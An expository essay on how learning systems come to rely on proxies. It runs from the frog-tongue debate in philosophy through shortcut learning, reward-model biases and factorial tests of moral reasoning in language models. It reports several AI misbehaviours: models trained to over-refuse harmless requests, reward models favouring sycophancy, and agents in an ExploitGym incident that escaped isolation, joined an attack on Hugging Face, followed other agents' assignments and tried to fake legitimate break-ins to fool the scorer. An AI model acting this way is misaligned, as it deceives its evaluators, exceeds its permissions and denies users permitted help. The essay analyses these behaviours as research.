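The proxy and the factor have been clear so far, but with simpler systems it may be unclear which of several features the system responds to. The standard example is the leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*, which shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of vision. In its natural habitat such things are often flies, which are food, but an airgun pellet will also set off the tongue. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) asks whether the brain state behind the snap represents a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if that state represents food, but not if it represents a small, dark, moving thing.

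If the brain state represented whatever caused it, it could never be in error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. If crumpled paper blowing down the street made someone think she saw a cat, her thought would represent "a cat or crumpled paper" and would be true. *Teleological theories* allow for error by appealing to functions. The function of a biological trait is, roughly, whatever it did in the past that led natural selection to favour it. A heart has the function of pumping blood even if it is too damaged to do so. Likewise, a brain state can have the function of occurring when food is present even if it sometimes occurs without food.

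The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that functions cannot decide between the candidates. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that natural selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping helped animals survive, so thumping is not a function of the heart. This reply rules out thumping because it is a side effect, but it does not help with the frog. Frogs got their food by detecting small moving things, so both the detecting and the swallowing of something nutritious helped them survive.

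### Choosing a content

Ruth Millikan chooses between the candidates by looking at how the rest of the animal uses the brain state. The state guides the tongue, and snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on her theory the state represents food. But food alone did not guarantee success. The fly also had to be free of infection, and there had to be no crow waiting to eat the frog. Critics say the theory would have to include these conditions too in what the state represents.

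Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system can respond to. Nutritional value makes no difference to the frog's eye, so natural selection cannot have favoured frogs for responding to it. On her theory, the frog's brain state represents something small, dark and moving. Her theory still allows for mistakes, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. Critics ask why the brain state does not represent something closer to the eye, such as the pattern of light on the retina. Neander answers that the visual system responds to the moving object by responding to the light, and not the other way round. Bergman reports that many philosophers find this answer unsuccessful.

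Paul Pietroski's imaginary species, the kimu, makes the disagreement clearer. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. Those kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski says the brain state represents red, but on Millikan's theory it represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction.

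Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. In this dissociating case, red and safety call for different behaviour, and the kimu follow red. Millikan can accept this and still say that the flag has misled the kimu about the snorf, because she distinguishes what causes a representation from what it represents. Pietroski would say that the kimu have correctly seen something red. A behavioural test can show which feature an animal's actions follow, but it cannot show on its own whether the animal has made an error.

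In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga proposes a way to determine what neurons represent when several features occur together. His example is a group of neurons that dragonflies use to catch prey. For simplicity, he supposes that they hunt only mosquitoes. The prey is small, dark and nutritious, and each of these features helps explain why the hunt succeeds. His theory selects the feature that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, dark and nutritious, so the neurons represent a mosquito.

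The proposal gives a sensible answer for prey, but it would help the bank less. Neither the ability to repay nor tidy writing explains the other. A careful temperament might explain both, but the bank did not set out to detect temperament.

### Bergman's reply

Millikan and Neander agree about what frogs do and which facts helped their ancestors survive. They disagree about which of these facts to call the content, and neither has a neutral way to show that the other is wrong. Bergman concludes that the frog's state has several contents and that searching for a single one is a mistake. The possible contents are still limited. Airgun pellets, for example, are excluded because catching them never helped frogs survive.

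Philosophers disagree about most things, so their disagreement about a question is weak evidence that it has no single answer. Bergman's case is stronger because the two sides agree on so many of the facts. Artiga objects that scientists and ordinary people assume that mental states generally have one content, even when they disagree about what it is. He also thinks it outlandish to say that a dragonfly represents a black, nutritious, unpoisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito.

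Bergman answers in a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), that people may pick out one content for convenience, depending on what they want to explain. Someone studying the frog's vision will find it useful to talk about specks, and someone studying how the frog survives will talk about insects. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet is correct in one respect and mistaken in another. Bergman also gives up an argument from the earlier paper, which defended this kind of indeterminacy by comparing it to the vagueness of words like "bald", and now thinks the two are probably different phenomena.

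Bergman does not think every representation is indeterminate in this way. Real frogs can learn very little about what to snap at, but Bergman imagines one that has swallowed airgun pellets, found them unpleasant, and learned to ignore specks after hearing the gun's pop. If its brain state represented specks, learning would have made the frog worse at detecting them, even though it now feeds itself better. It seems more natural to say that the state represented food all along and that the frog has become better at recognising it. The argument comes from Dretske, who thought that a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing must represent that thing rather than its changing signs.

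Like the news about the clerk, the pop indicates to this frog that a usually informative sign is uninformative here, and the frog discounts the sign. The ability to do this distinguished evidence from a substitute in the lending example, and here it also narrows down what the state represents. But the argument is not conclusive, because Bergman credits Peter Schulte with another reading, on which learning changes what the state represents. It might have represented specks before learning and specks without a pop afterwards.

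### When factor and proxy have never come apart

If the people in the first bank's file who could repay had been exactly the tidy ones, and every payslip had been up to date, the tidiness system and the payslip system would both have decided every case correctly. A process that rewarded correct decisions would then have rewarded them equally.

The systems still differ, even before anyone tests them, because they are disposed to disagree about an untidy applicant with good payslips. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about features that always occur together. Fodor assumes that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, but hearts and kidneys have different effects, so a detector can respond to one and not the other. A system's inputs also limit what it can be responding to. A lender that receives only a photograph of the applicant's handwriting cannot be responding to her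 payslips, however well its decisions have matched them.

A perfect record is also compatible with stranger rules, such as approving people who can repay until 2030 and people with red hair after that. Bergman answers that any theory needs some distinction between natural and artificial similarities, and that theories of content have no special duty to supply it. This answer does not exclude a rule based on tidiness, because tidiness is an ordinary feature that a system could easily pick up.

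The bank can say when the system is wrong even if the record and the system's dispositions still leave it unclear what an internal state represents. Philosophers look for the frog's standard in its ancestry because nobody has given it one, but the bank has already chosen ability to repay as the standard for its system. Approving a tidy applicant whose records show that she cannot repay is therefore a mistake, whether the system misjudged her ability to repay or correctly detected her tidiness.

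The question of awareness is harder to avoid, because awareness means representing the factor as bearing on the decision. Suppose a state inside the lending system has always been active for applicants who were both tidy and able to repay. If the state only triggers approval, there may be no good reason to say it represents one feature rather than the other. Bergman suggests that what a state represents becomes more determinate when a system uses it for many purposes, because it then represents whatever has to be true for all of those uses to succeed. If the same state also set the size of the loan and predicted which customers would need a reminder, the ability to repay, rather than tidiness, would explain why all these uses worked.

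## How training leads a system to rely on proxies

A system that learns from examples gets its rule from a file of cases labelled with the correct verdicts. During training, the system repeatedly decides cases, and a formula called the *loss* measures how far each decision is from the recorded verdict. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers, its *parameters*, to reduce the loss. A file of loan applications, for example, records whether each applicant should have had a loan but not why, so the reason plays no part in the adjustment.

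If tidiness and payslips both give the right verdict on every application in the file, the tidiness rule and the payslip rule have the same loss. Training on the file repeatedly, or on more applications of the same kind, does not change this. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a similar tie in language models, where the loss gives identical gradients (the signals used to adjust the model) whether a model learns a correlation or the causal relation behind it. This is true of gradients with respect to the system's outputs. But the parameters may be able to produce those outputs more easily from tidiness than from payslips, and then training will favour tidiness even though both rules fit the data equally well.

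### How the tie is broken

Suppose a very simple lender multiplies a number for tidiness and a number for payslips by separate weights, adds the results, and approves the loan if the total is above zero. Both weights start at zero. The tidiness number is either 3 or −3, the payslip number is either 1 or −1, and the two always have the same sign in training. The standard algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so the tidiness weight grows three times as fast. When the payslip weight reaches 1, the tidiness weight is 3. An untidy applicant with good payslips then scores (3 × −3) + (1 × 1) = −8, and the lender refuses her. Both features predicted the verdict perfectly in training, but the lender follows tidiness because its numbers were larger.

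Hermann and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), distinguish a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity as the fraction of cases in which the feature points to the recorded verdict. Tidiness had a predictivity of 0.96 in the bank's original file. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use a feature, which is much harder to define mathematically. One proposal is to check how well a simple linear formula can read the feature off an untrained network.

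In the simple lender, the size of the inputs matters only because the two features never disagree. If they sometimes disagreed and neither was always right, enough training would set the weights by how well each feature predicts. More complex networks do this less reliably. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), experiments on availability found a stronger bias towards shortcuts in non-linear models, especially deep ones, and earlier work found that networks prefer easy features even when harder ones predict better.

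*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in every image. One class always had a 0 and a car, the other a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and networks trained with several standard methods for improving robustness did the same. *From the Loss Landscape* examines the most important components of networks trained on this task and finds that the networks do learn something about the photograph. A network can therefore contain information about a feature without using it to make decisions.

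The preference for the digit also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar composite images and varied the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. With the standard function, networks tended to take the shortcut. Other functions could steer them towards either half of the image but did not eliminate shortcut learning. The images were equally ambiguous in every case, so the difference came from preferences built into the network.

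### Noise and the amount of data

When one rule predicts better but another is easier to learn, the amount of training data can determine which one a system learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a learner as if it were trying to write the shortest description of the verdicts in its training data. The description consists of a rule and corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong. For *N* cases, its length in bits is *L* + *N* × *c*, where *L* is the number of bits needed to state the rule and *c* is the average number of bits per case needed for corrections.

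Suppose the tidiness rule takes 20 bits to state and is right 96 per cent of the time, while the payslip rule takes 200 bits and is right 99 per cent. The standard formula for coding yes-or-no answers gives about 0.242 bits per case to correct the tidiness rule's errors and 0.081 to correct the payslip rule's.

| Applications in the file | Tidiness rule | Payslip rule | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
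| 1,000 | 20 + 242 = 262 bits | 200 + 81 = 281 bits | Tidiness |
| 2,000 | 20 + 485 = 505 bits | 200 + 162 = 362 bits | Payslips |

The payslip rule becomes the better choice at about 1,115 applications. If both rules were right 96 per cent of the time, as in the bank's original file, the tidiness rule would be the better choice no matter how many applications of the same kind the bank added.

Mistakes in the recorded verdicts make the better rule harder to learn. If a clerk enters a random 10 per cent of them wrongly, the payslip rule matches 89.2 per cent of the verdicts and the tidiness rule 86.8 per cent. Because this lead is small, the learner needs about 2,600 applications before the payslip rule's better fit makes up for its extra 180 bits.

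More data can also make a system less reliable. Suppose each branch of the bank stamps its forms with its own pattern, and customers at some branches repay more often. With enough applications, the learner can predict better for existing branches by memorising all the stamps and combining them with the payslips, but this may fail at a new branch. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a range of dataset sizes that are large enough for the learner to give up the simple proxy but too small for it to learn the complicated one.

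Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to say whether the digit in an image was smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was a simple proxy, and a strip of pixels at the edge carried patterns that a network could use only by memorising them. They report that the networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts. The experiment supports the theory for features whose complexity the researchers controlled. Applying the theory to the bank would be harder, because nobody knows how many bits a network needs to represent the ability to repay.

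### Shortcuts and the coin

Geirhos and colleagues coined the term *shortcut learning* in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) for the tendency of deep networks to exploit surface regularities instead of learning the intended task. The watermark classifier is an example. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that there is still no agreed definition of a shortcut and proposes identifying one by how a model performs when two features conflict. Under that definition, showing that a model has learned a shortcut requires testing it on cases where the features conflict.

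*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the more general problem of *underspecification*, in which several models do equally well in training but behave differently in use, and reports finding it in many areas of machine learning. Underspecification can occur even when none of the models uses a shortcut, as long as the training results don't settle which model to choose.

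The same thing can happen to a system that learns to act. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often missed it and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The reward was correct in every training game, but going to the end had always earned the same amount as getting the coin.

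The agent still picked up many coins on the way, so its score overstates how much the coin's position influenced it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that it would carry on past the coin. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than they estimated an agent that ignored it would. The coin may therefore have had some influence on their agent, but much less than the end of the level did.

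Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer when they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level then found it anywhere in the level. Moving the coin away from the end gave the two rules different rewards, which 100,000 levels with the coin at the end could not do.

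### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Safety training can teach a language model a proxy for harm in the same way. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, but these requests also contain harmless content. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video is also a request for help making a video. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless elements *refusal triggers* and tests whether models learn to refuse because of them.

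They used GPT-4o, a language model, to remove the harmful part of each training request. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version at three levels. At the first level, it changed the words but kept every person, object and action. It could drop one of these at the second level and several at the third. At the third level, the filing cabinet request became a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

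The table gives the percentage of these harmless requests that two models refused before and after safety training. The models were Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything before the training. The training combined harmful requests with ordinary ones that the models were supposed to answer, and gave the harmful ones a weight of 0.2.

| Harmless request | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
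|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Same content in other words | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One element may be missing | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several elements may be missing | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

The models refused less often as the requests became less like the training examples. But paraphrasing alone made almost no difference, so the models were not responding to exact words. They seem to have learned to refuse requests about the things and actions that had appeared alongside harm. Llama 2 refused the vaguer requests less often even before the training, which explains some of its decline. Llama 3 gives clearer evidence, because its refusals before training hardly changed from one level to the next.

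When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of the original harmless requests and 96.4 per cent of the most heavily rewritten versions. We can learn little about triggers from this result, because every training example called for a refusal, so a rule of refusing everything would have fitted the data perfectly.

Xue and colleagues also found that the ordinary requests Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers, in the model's internal representations, than the ones it answered. Stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. Llama 3 refused 95.8 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems when trained with about 22,000 general-purpose examples of ordinary requests, but 1.0 per cent when trained with 248 examples built from the triggers. For a set of everyday requests, the figures were 57.2 and 21.1 per cent. On one set of harmful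 requests, the share it failed to refuse rose from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent before any safety training.

The 248 examples worked like moving the coin in the game, because they showed the model the usual signs of harm without the harm. They did not solve the problem. According to the paper, its method brings refusals of harmless requests below their level before safety training, but in its own results for this form of training, Llama 3 refused more often than before safety training on all five sets of harmless requests. The study detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miscount borderline answers.

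### When the verdicts reward the proxy

So far the recorded verdicts have been right, apart from random mistakes. Suppose instead that the bank's file records the decisions of a former clerk who approved every tidy application and no others. The tidiness rule now matches all 1,000 verdicts. A system that judged perfectly who could repay would match only 960, and would be marked wrong on the 40 dissociating cases. More data of this kind would make the system more certain to learn tidiness, because that rule fits the verdicts best.

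Developers of language models face this problem when they train on people's preferences. They first train a *reward model*, which scores answers, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first answer, σ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>), where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the scores and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). If people choose the answer that agrees with them in 60 per cent of otherwise equal pairs, the best-fitting reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

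Written principles do not necessarily prevent a system from learning to rely on proxies. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that Gemma, a language model, expressed when guided by the constitution written for another model, Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the reward model gave it a positive weight. Because this reward model scores named behaviours separately, the researchers could see the problem and forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviour.

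*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on questions that contained a user's mistake. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For a substantial share of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Training a language model on those scores would reward it for agreeing with the mistake.

Length and format can also earn reward. *Debiasing Reward Models* lists the number of characters and paragraphs among the features that may raise a score whether or not the answer is more helpful. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The correct answers came in a concise version averaging 171 words and a wordy version averaging 477, while the wrong answers averaged 184. An older model did no better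 than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was wordy, which suggests that the model was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a wrong answer over a correct but wordy one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect.

All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hesitant one, accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length, hesitation and answer order by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation. This did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences for particular language models' writing styles.

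*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers sometimes earn more reward because they contain more useful information, so part of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate. A reward model that treated length as evidence of useful information would stop rewarding it once the extra words added nothing. A penalty on every long answer would ignore whether the extra words were useful. The paper also cites work showing that a language model trained to exploit either length or sycophancy becomes more prone to the other.

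### The agents that wanted to understand their scorer

If training rewards a score, a capable system might learn to pursue the score itself. An incident in July 2026 may be an example. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

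The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness, so they looked for ways to fake a legitimate break-in. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the calculated flags would have passed.

METR had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

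The attempts at forgery are better evidence than these percentages that the agents were responding to scoring, because a faked break-in is useful only for passing, whereas a stolen solution might help an agent do the task. The agents also put a lot of effort into satisfying a check that they wrongly believed the scorer ran, which is further evidence. Many recognised in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task, so they had not simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

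However, many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. An agent committed to the task should have reported that it was impossible. Still, the incident does not show whether the same agents would have chosen a passing score over an honest solution if they could have achieved either.

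Not all the agents were pursuing their own scores. Some gave up their chance of passing to run experiments that might help others cheat, and 25 of the 100 had joined the attack at least partly because another agent assigned them to it. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed such assignments. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings cannot show that rewarding scores had taught the agents to pursue them.

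## Tests that set the factor against the proxy

If the intended rule and a shortcut both fit the training cases, both will usually do well on an ordinary accuracy test too. Suppose that judging by tidiness and judging by ability to repay lead to the same decision on 98 per cent of loan applications. If a bank tests its lender on 50 random applications, the probability that the two rules agree on all of them is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.36, and a system that judged only by tidiness would then get a perfect score. The bank needs 149 applications for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on which the rules disagree.

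One dissociating case is rarely enough, because some are untidy applicants who can repay and others are tidy applicants who cannot, and a system may handle one kind well and the other badly. If the two kinds are equally common, the bank needs 366 applications for a 95 per cent chance of at least one of each. Even 1,000 applications would contain about 20 dissociating cases. The tidiness system would get all 20 wrong and still score about 98 per cent, a higher score than that of a lender that reads payslips but misjudges 3 per cent of applicants.

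Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a case from robotics in which controllers with similar benchmark scores differed in whether they depended on the robot's sensors. Simple oscillators, which move a robot's legs in a fixed rhythm without using its sensors, are competitive with trained controllers on the usual walking benchmarks. The difference became visible when researchers added noise to the sensors, which made the trained controllers much worse while the oscillators kept working.

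### Four kinds of application

The bank can build dissociating cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. It writes sets of test documents that clearly show the applicant either can or cannot repay, and pairs each set with both a tidy form and an untidy one. This gives equal numbers of four kinds of application. The table shows the percentage of each kind that each of four lenders would approve. The mixed lender decides by the documents in 70 per cent of files and by tidiness in the rest.

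| Documents | Form | Tracker | Tidiness system | Mixed lender | Lender that demands both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Tidy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Good | Untidy | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Bad | Tidy | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Bad | Untidy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle rows separate the lenders, because all four agree on the first and last. The bank measures the effect of the documents by subtracting the average approval rate for bad documents from the average for good ones. The difference is 100 percentage points for the tracker, 0 for the tidiness system and 70 for the mixed lender. The same calculation for tidiness gives 0, 100 and 30.

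These averages can hide how a lender decides. The lender that demands both good documents and a tidy form scores 50 on each, and so would a lender that followed the documents in half the files and tidiness in the other half. But the second lender would approve half of the untidy applicants with good documents, while the first would approve none. The bank should therefore look at all four approval rates. It should also run each file several times. If the mixed lender refuses the same 30 per cent of untidy applicants every time, it is treating some files differently from others, as the watermark classifier did with different photographs. If it refuses each of them about 30 per cent of the time, its decisions are partly random.

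The documents in the test have to be decisive, because a tracker may use tidiness as evidence when its other evidence is weak. In the earlier example, a tidy form multiplied the odds of repayment by 9 and an untidy form divided them by 9. Suppose good documents only tripled the odds and bad ones cut them to a third. A tracker that starts from even odds and lends at a probability of 0.8 would approve only tidy applicants with good documents, so it would make the same decisions as the lender that demands both. If the documents multiply or divide the odds by 99, tidiness cannot change the tracker's decision.

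A perfect result on a small test still leaves some doubt. A lender that followed tidiness in 6 per cent of the cases where tidiness and the relevant factor point to different decisions would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 50 such cases right in a row. The result also covers only the proxy that the bank chose to vary.

### Estimating weights from past decisions

Someone who wants to know how a court or a bank decides may have only its past cases to go on. Psychologists have a method for this called *policy capturing*, which looks for the weights on the available cues that best predict a decision-maker's verdicts. It often uses a formula from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model:

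*J* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>2</sub> + …

*J* is the judgement, each *C* is a cue, such as income or tidiness, and each β is the weight on that cue. If a lender's decisions show a large weight on income and almost none on tidiness, the lender appears to be using income.

The method works badly when two cues nearly always agree, because only the cases in which they differ can show which one the lender is using. If each of two yes-or-no cues is present in half the cases and they agree in 98 per cent, their correlation *r* is 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96. In ordinary linear regression, this multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>), or about 13, so the bank would need roughly 13 times as many cases to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated cues. The four-cell design avoids this problem because the correlation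 between its cues is zero.

*Ridge regression*, a common remedy, steadies the estimates by penalising large weights, but it can introduce another error. If tidiness and payslips always agreed, a weight of 2 on payslips alone would predict the same decisions as a weight of 1 on each. The penalty is based on the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so ridge regression would give the two equal weights even if the lender had never considered tidiness.

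Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used ridge regression to compare how language models and two organisations weight cues when making decisions. The first organisation was the European Court of Human Rights. They had a language model code 1,000 of the court's cases on the right to a fair trial as 45 yes-or-no cues each, and asked ten models to decide the cases. They compared each model's weights with the court's by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with weights closer to the court's also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85 across the ten models and three ways of prompting them. When Weller and Barkett told the models which cues the court weighted most, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by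 0.91.

The second comparison used a well-known set of German consumer credit decisions. On a balanced sample of 600 applicants, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 per cent as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68 per cent as good. These are very different lending policies, but the models' accuracy was 52.5 and 48.3 per cent, both close to guessing. All five models tested had weights almost unrelated to the bank's.

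This was not clearly a fault in the models. The bank's past decisions gave about as much weight to an applicant's sex and marital status as to length of employment, and nearly as much to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. The models relied less on these attributes. A model with a similarity of 1 might have reproduced the bank's discrimination. Matching the weights in past decisions shows that a model follows the intended criterion only if those decisions followed it.

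Weller and Barkett call what they measure "process alignment", but they infer the weights from inputs and outputs, so two systems with the same weights could still work differently inside. The weights are also less reliable when the formula fits poorly. The court's cues predicted its verdicts only moderately (a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the formula missed much of what influenced the judges.

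### Moral performance and moral competence

Moral judgement is harder to test than lending because people often disagree about the right answer. Many evaluations therefore compare a model's verdicts with people's. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticises this approach for neglecting the reasoning that real decisions require. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds that many tests point out the morally relevant features in advance. The model then doesn't have to find those features itself, like a lender who receives a file with the applicant's debts highlighted.

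Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, reports that they distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence is close to tracking, and the distinction resembles that between an action's rightness and its moral worth. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it.

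They call the first difficulty the *facsimile problem*. A model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*). Models have read most of the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer to a famous dilemma may come from memory. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that are new to the model and make it hard to guess the answer the questioner wants. One of their examples is an artificial insemination case with very tangled family relationships.

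Adversarial questions can expose imitation, but evidence of competence also requires showing that a model's answers change when they should. Haas and colleagues suggest writing each question with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and others not, which applies the four-cell design to ethics. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answer should change when the party is added to the question but not when Monday is replaced with Tuesday.

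Researchers who use the proposal must still decide what is relevant. Haas and colleagues accept that this varies between cultures and areas of life, and suggest that researchers may need different evaluations for different cultures. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

### The weather and the user's opinion

Haas and several of the same colleagues later ran a large experiment of this kind, reported in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026). They simulated conversations in which a user describes a dilemma, gives one reason for acting and one against, and asks what to do. Half of the 200 dilemmas were everyday ones and half were ones an AI agent might face. The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, and whether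 the user said "I think I should", "I think I should not" or neither. They also varied whether the user added nothing, something relevant or a remark about the weather, and they tested each addition both with and without capital letters. Running every combination on four models produced 48,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four models tested, also rated each final answer from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

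The remarks about the weather made no significant difference to any model, but the relevant additions did. In one of these, a user wondering whether to expose a resort's unethical practices added that there was no WiFi and that they were leaving in two hours. In the everyday dilemmas, additions like this moved the average answer by up to 0.66 points.

Two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro also moved towards the user's opinion, by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale. In some cases the shift was as large as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. When the user had stated an opinion, models were more likely to justify it, for example by telling the user that they could proceed with a clear conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*, because the justification changes along with the verdict.

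The two results are consistent if we consider which features could have become proxies in training. The weather has no particular connection with which answer people prefer, so a model had little opportunity to learn to rely on it. Agreement with the user does have such a connection, and reward models often score it highly. Ignoring the weather is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to the reasons that justify its answers.

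Changing the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of these reversals may have been noise. Tennant and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, but commercial models can still give different answers to the same question, and the researchers did not repeat the conversations because of the cost. Noise would not explain why the later reason had more influence on all four models when the reasons arrived in separate messages.

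van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the noise directly. They collected 2,939 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and asked four models to say who was at fault. On average, a model disagreed with itself in 8.3 per cent of cases when the researchers simply asked again. Small edits, such as changing the time of day or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, so there is no sign that they mattered. Rewriting the post from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent.

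The instructions for answering made at least as much difference. On a sample of 1,200 texts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for it after, or moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which sets a model's general task. None of these changes affects who was at fault, yet verdicts in these formats agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. When the models responded freely, without instructions, they blamed the narrator far less often, but this comparison is less reliable because another model had to turn their advice into verdicts.

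### The clash over distractors

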